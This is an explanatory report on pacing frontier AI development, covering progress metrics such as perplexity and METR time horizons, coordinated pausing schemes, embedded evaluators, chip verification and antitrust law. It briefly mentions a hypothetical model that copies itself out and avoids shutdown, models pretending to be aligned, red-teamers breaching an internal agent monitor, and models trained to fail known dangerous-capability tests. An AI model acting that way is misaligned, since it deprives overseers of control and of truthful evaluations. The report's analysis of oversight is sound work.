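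So far, the developers have mostly matched one another in what they say and in admitting outsiders, and there is little evidence that they slowed down because their rivals did. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, but the two paused training in different months and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. When Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other developers, he acknowledged that some might refuse. The pauses do give each company a little more reason to believe that the other is willing to make sacrifices, which could help in a later agreement.

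### The opponents of pacing and the critics who want more

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the most prominent opponent in the industry. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, where Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown the same day, Huang advised developers to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Later, at the White House, he questioned Amodei about his warnings and led the push to rename AI "super intelligence" (Stan, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, 2026).

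In December Huang argued that the US must win the global AI competition and that open models would let all Americans, not just a handful of companies, build with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*. A slowdown could hurt Nvidia's sales, but Huang's point about concentration doesn't depend on his motives. Rules that only the richest companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition, whether or not the danger the rules address is real.

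This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Altman took it seriously in a podcast in July, saying that much of the concern about safety was justified but that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for putting a few companies in control. He thought the hardest part of slowing down had been finding a way to do it that would neither shut out competitors through regulation nor look like collusion. OpenAI's own interests had just become more obvious. Inc. Russia reports that after China's Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight, Dean Ball, said such models could undermine the business of the leading developers.

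Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that he shouldn't be the one to decide. Karpf says that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf would rather the government set the rules and hold companies liable for the harm they cause. He thinks that without the threat of official penalties, the industry will end up controlling its outside monitors.

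Anthropic's conduct gives some support to both sides. It removed its earlier promise to pause when keeping it might become expensive, as Karpf would expect. It also backs three bills that would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. These would hamper its Chinese competitors, though by Amodei's reasoning a larger American lead would also allow a longer delay. But Amodei opposes broad limits on state safety laws and thinks developers should remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal laws. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably ask Congress to override state laws and protect firms that comply with federal ones.

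Other critics think pacing asks for far too little. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes a commenter on the employees' statement who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, and who objected to talk of realising AI's potential when avoiding catastrophe was so much more urgent. A six-week delay is trivial to someone with that view, but could look excessive to someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. The dispute over pacing therefore partly repeats the disagreement between the two groups of forecasters.

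Zvi thinks even the best safety practices in the industry are badly inadequate, so Anthropic does harm by racing to stay ahead, even if it also persuades competitors to copy its practices. He agrees that a pause by American companies alone might let China take the lead, but believes the US has more room to slow down than Amodei allows. He wants to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If so, better coordination could eventually change Amodei's position, but otherwise even proof that everyone else was willing to stop would change it little.

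Zvi welcomed the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit evaluators, but he reports that neither company has given them the full access it promised. Both have let evaluators in, he writes, but the companies have trade secrets to protect and find complete access expensive and inconvenient.

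## Common yardsticks, outside checks and the law on joint limits

Even if every frontier developer believed that AI was advancing too fast, each would still race if it doubted that the others would slow down. To rely on them, it would want a shared measure of progress, a limit on that measure, a way to check that rivals were keeping to the limit, and legal advice that the arrangement was lawful. By December 2026, people inside and outside the companies had made serious proposals for each of these, but no group of developers had combined them.

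### What to measure

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the simplest candidate for a common yardstick. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. A developer can work it out in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, so a limit on compute can prevent a dangerous model from being trained.

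But compute measures only what goes into a model, and developers keep getting better performance from the same amount. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining than the model before it, yet GPT-5 took first place on Epoch's index. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need 10²⁶ in two years and 10²⁵ in four, so a fixed cap would allow better models every year.

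METR investigated why Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A regulator who tracked only compute would have missed the speed-up.

METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, comes closer to what people want to know. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that it puts very different tests on one scale, with tasks that take a software developer anywhere from a few seconds to most of a working day.

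The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, but only 27-minute tasks 80% of the time. A rule requiring developers to stop at four hours would have applied to the model if the rule used a 50% success rate, but at 80% the model would have been far below the limit.

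METR had so little data on long tasks that its upper estimate for the same model was over 20 hours. The problem had worsened by May 2026, when METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. It could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to find skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one, and the models may have improved by then.

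Dangerous-capability tests check directly for abilities people fear, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. They are the obvious basis for a capability threshold, but people can disagree about what a result means, especially if the threshold is a phrase instead of a number. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research by AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared that policy with her colleagues' report on the company and thought the threshold had apparently been crossed already. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If several developers had agreed to pause at that threshold, they would have needed somebody to decide whether it had been crossed.

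### Perplexity as a common scale

Perplexity, the measure that OpenAI proposed in November 2026, doesn't depend on any particular task. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, starts from the way developers pretrain a model, which is to make it predict text. The model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. On a text it has never seen, its log-perplexity is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

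L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The logarithms add up to about −3.22, so L is about 0.80, compared with 0 for a perfect predictor. Perplexity is e to the power of L, here about 2.24, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens at each step.

OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table also shows what each score would mean if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

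| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

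Pachocki wants developers to promise not to exceed a certain score until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, as judged by a concrete milestone set in advance. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. Once developers reached the milestone, they could move on to the next limit. He thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining "as soon as 2027", too fast for safety research to keep up. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

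Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Differences in how models split text into tokens make comparison harder. If a model gives a word a 25% chance and treats it as one token, the penalty is 1.39. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, the average penalty per token is 0.69, although the prediction is equally good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change in how the company divided text after GPT-4.

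Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the top score on Epoch's index rose by 24 points. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of the progress that came from teaching models to reason.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. If it were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and so would going from 0.70 to 0.65, even though the second step is half as large. Near the lowest achievable score, a small gap between two limits could therefore represent a big jump in ability.

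Cotra welcomed the publication and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Another METR employee, posting as Tenobrus in a personal capacity, was unsure whether it was the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This seems the most serious objection to using perplexity alone, because without such predictions even a limit precise to two decimal places may be set at the wrong score.

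The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said companies' scores weren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz would at first accept scores that are comparable only between one company's successive models, because they would at least show whether that company was speeding up.

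Companies now want the best scores they can get, because good scores attract customers. If a limit were tied to those scores, a company close to it would want to look less advanced than it was.

| Measure | Available before training? | How a developer could stay within the limit and still advance |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Use more efficient methods, or copy what another model has learned |
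| Time horizon | No | Test the model without its best tools and instructions |
| Dangerous-capability tests | No | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to fail the known tests |
| Log-perplexity | Roughly, from smaller training runs | Stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the effort into reinforcement learning |

Using several measures together would make this harder. For example, a developer that held perplexity steady while its models' time horizon doubled would have to explain why. Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

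### When to stop and when to resume

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a coordinated pausing scheme in 2023. In the account given by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, it works like this:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
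4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A finds in March that its new model can copy itself to outside computers and avoid being shut down. If A stopped alone, developer B could build an equivalent model in April and take the lead. Under the scheme, B stops as well, so A loses little by being honest. This is the scheme's main advantage over the promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, which would have stopped only Anthropic.

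The scheme depends on all developers testing equally thoroughly. A developer that doesn't run a test can't fail it, so it could continue until someone else reported a problem. The developers would also have to agree on what makes two models similar. C might argue, perhaps rightly, that its model has a different design and shouldn't have to wait for A's problem to be solved.

Pachocki's limit would take effect earlier than this one, before anyone built a model that failed a test. That would give more protection against capabilities nobody has thought to test for, but would also make developers more likely to stop where there is no danger.

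In November, Amodei asked Congress to require a gap of 60 to 90 days between finishing a frontier model and using it to build more capable ones. A qualified agency could extend the gap, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The proposal doesn't require anyone to identify a danger point. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

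Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, much shorter than the period Amodei recommends, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The rule applies to new models that advance the frontier and exempts safety work. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

How much this would slow a company depends on how much the new model would speed up its researchers, who can still use the previous model during the wait. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, a 75-day wait means they lose the equivalent of 12.5 days' work at the new speed. If it would have doubled their speed, they lose 37.5 days. With a 14-day wait, the losses are about two days and seven days. So the company loses the most time when the new model is a big step forward, which is also when people most need time to study it.

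A waiting period also limits how often AI can help build its own successor, however fast training becomes. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 such generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow about four to six. A 90-day wait would already affect Anthropic, which finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express. The July model couldn't have contributed to new models until October, by which time the last of the three was finished or nearly so.

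Deciding what counts is difficult. A company could make many small updates, none of which advances the frontier by itself, or describe reliability work as safety research when it also makes the model more capable. A developer that waits alone also lets its rivals use that time, which may be why Anthropic began with two weeks instead of three months.

Amodei proposed the waiting period as one of five principles for legislation. The others are required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the pacing principle as safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing further, which is close to Pachocki's idea.

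It also reports AI safety experts' criticism that the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, repeated the charge of regulatory capture and complained that Amodei gave no thought to who would control the regulator.

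### What evaluators can see from inside

Limits like these need somebody to check them where the work is done. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

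Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier would receive more information and could publish without approval.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. The expertise includes noticing when a test has gone wrong because the model is pretending to be aligned. Anthropic compared the arrangement, which gives an NGO employee-level access, to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

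The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. CNA adds that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it depends on the companies for access and free use of their models, and could lose both if it fell out with them.

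METR's separate 11-week investigation of Anthropic's speed is the best evidence of what close access can reveal. It began in August, before the company announced the embedded team. METR's more exact figure for the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own combined index of test scores. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

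METR also compared this evidence with Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This is a strong argument for outside checks, because Anthropic is among the most open developers and readers of its report would still have underestimated how fast it was moving. Part of the difference between public and private figures comes from unreleased models, which raised METR's figure above the speed-up of 1.7 given in the documentation for one released model, Haiku 5.5.

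Still, the public can't check METR's work. According to Infobae, METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His second reason has some merit even if it is also an excuse, because some game models suggest that revealing capabilities can worsen a race.

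Evaluators have also tested the companies' safeguards. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving agents inside the company. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had in a similar exercise at Anthropic. Developers have good reason to welcome these tests because they can fix the vulnerabilities found. They would be less happy for an evaluator to tell rivals about their breach of a joint limit.

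An evaluator might need to publish very little for that purpose. It could bring its own secret text, run each developer's newest model on it inside the developer's building, and announce only whether the model was within the limit. If it calculated the penalty per character instead of per token, companies that divide text differently would get comparable scores. Each developer would learn whether its rivals had complied, but not how close behind those rivals were. The evaluator would have to use fresh text each time and confirm that it was testing the developer's most advanced model.

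Mowshowitz doubts that paperwork could do the same job. In his reply to Amodei's essay, he argues that a developer could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and keeps another as its real policy. He wants Amodei to explain what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

Secrets can also leak from evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An organisation holding three rivals' secrets would attract more capable attackers.

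### Checks between states

Rival governments are unlikely to host each other's evaluators. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, distinguished the jobs that international bodies might do, from building agreement about risks and setting standards to monitoring compliance and controlling the inputs to AI. In 2023 they found early work on agreement and standards but little oversight or certification. American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment already restricted inputs, but those countries had imposed them on China without its agreement.

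Ho and colleagues expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but thought it might be partly feasible because great powers could share an interest in safety.

Chips are the most promising thing to monitor. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips for about three months. A computing centre of that size uses hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and satellites can see its buildings and cooling equipment. Sales records could show roughly where the chips went.

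But a count of chips shows only what a country is able to do. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and one estimate in Transformer's article was that OpenAI used 44% of its computing power to answer questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips had run. The 2025 work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees explores getting them by protecting AI chips from tampering and having secure hardware check whether their use complies with an agreed rule. In principle, the other side could then verify the result without seeing the work itself. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and the many chips already in use don't have it.

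Even perfect records would not show how capable a model was, and they would become less useful over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, work that needs 200,000 chips today will need 20,000 in two years and 2,000 in four, and a government could hide 2,000 chips in an ordinary office building. A treaty would have to lower its limit regularly. Otherwise it would become harder to sustain over time, as a pause between two countries does in Gan's model.

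States should therefore consider what inspectors can see when choosing a limit. Chip monitoring suits a ban on training runs above a certain size fairly well, but it doesn't suit a waiting period, because a chip's workload doesn't show which model suggested the experiment. To check a perplexity limit, someone would have to run the other country's best model, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to allow soon. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 involves no inspection.

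### Why a joint pause might be illegal

American developers would face a legal problem even if they solved the technical ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But a few kinds are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

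Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The court replied in effect that competition is presumed good under the law, and an industry can't decide otherwise.

Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were not party to any transaction. The case law also leaves some room for joint limits. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which he quotes on output limits, the court applied the rule of reason because sports teams must agree on some things in order to compete, but it still struck down the limits on televised football.

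The risk depends on how developers design the pause.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate | A court may still see a joint restraint |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | High | The agreement may be illegal per se |
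| A law requires developers to pause | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

Felstead observes that the features that make a pause reliable, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, also prove there was an agreement. A company that lost in court could have to pay three times the damage it caused. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to, so a company's lawyers might advise against joining a pause even if they thought a court would probably accept it.

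Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's publication of its scores avoid most of this legal trouble because each company acted alone. Competitors may also copy each other, since American courts don't treat similar behaviour by itself as proof of a conspiracy. Private conversations between chief executives about when to stop would make the same behaviour look much more like one. Each developer could therefore announce its own limit and let an independent evaluator report whether it was keeping to it. This would give the others some confidence without a signed agreement, but any developer could abandon its limit whenever it became expensive.

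### What the government could change

Encouragement from the White House probably wouldn't protect companies from antitrust liability if they agreed to a joint pause. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government officials gave no immunity. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is therefore a poor basis for a joint pause.

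The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could do more by issuing new guidance that describes the kinds of pause they would judge by the rule of reason. When Felstead wrote in June 2026, they were holding a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions had asked them to protect joint safety work. New guidance would reassure companies, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

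A statute would settle the matter more firmly. If Congress required developers to stop at a capability threshold, a developer that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Congress could also permit joint pauses under conditions such as a trigger confirmed by an independent evaluator, a time limit and a ban on discussing prices or customers. Felstead opposes any general exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow one that they couldn't use as cover for ordinary collusion.

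The main bills of 2026 deal more with checks than with limits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill in June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that it would place federal obligations on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in yearly revenue. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, a provision to which unions and consumer groups immediately objected.

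In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire verification organisations of their choice from those licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company used a model only internally. The article raises the concern that too few assessors would qualify and that the shortage would hurt new companies. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

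Neither kind of review would by itself allow companies to agree on a pause. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers might help more. They would let the government impose restrictions when a catastrophe was imminent, and a developer that obeyed would not be making an agreement with its rivals. By then, however, it could be too late for a pause meant to leave time for safety research. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to start again.

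An American law would also protect companies only from American lawsuits. The EU's founding treaty specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that bring wider benefits and give consumers a fair share of them, but developers that sell in Europe would have to show that their pause qualified.
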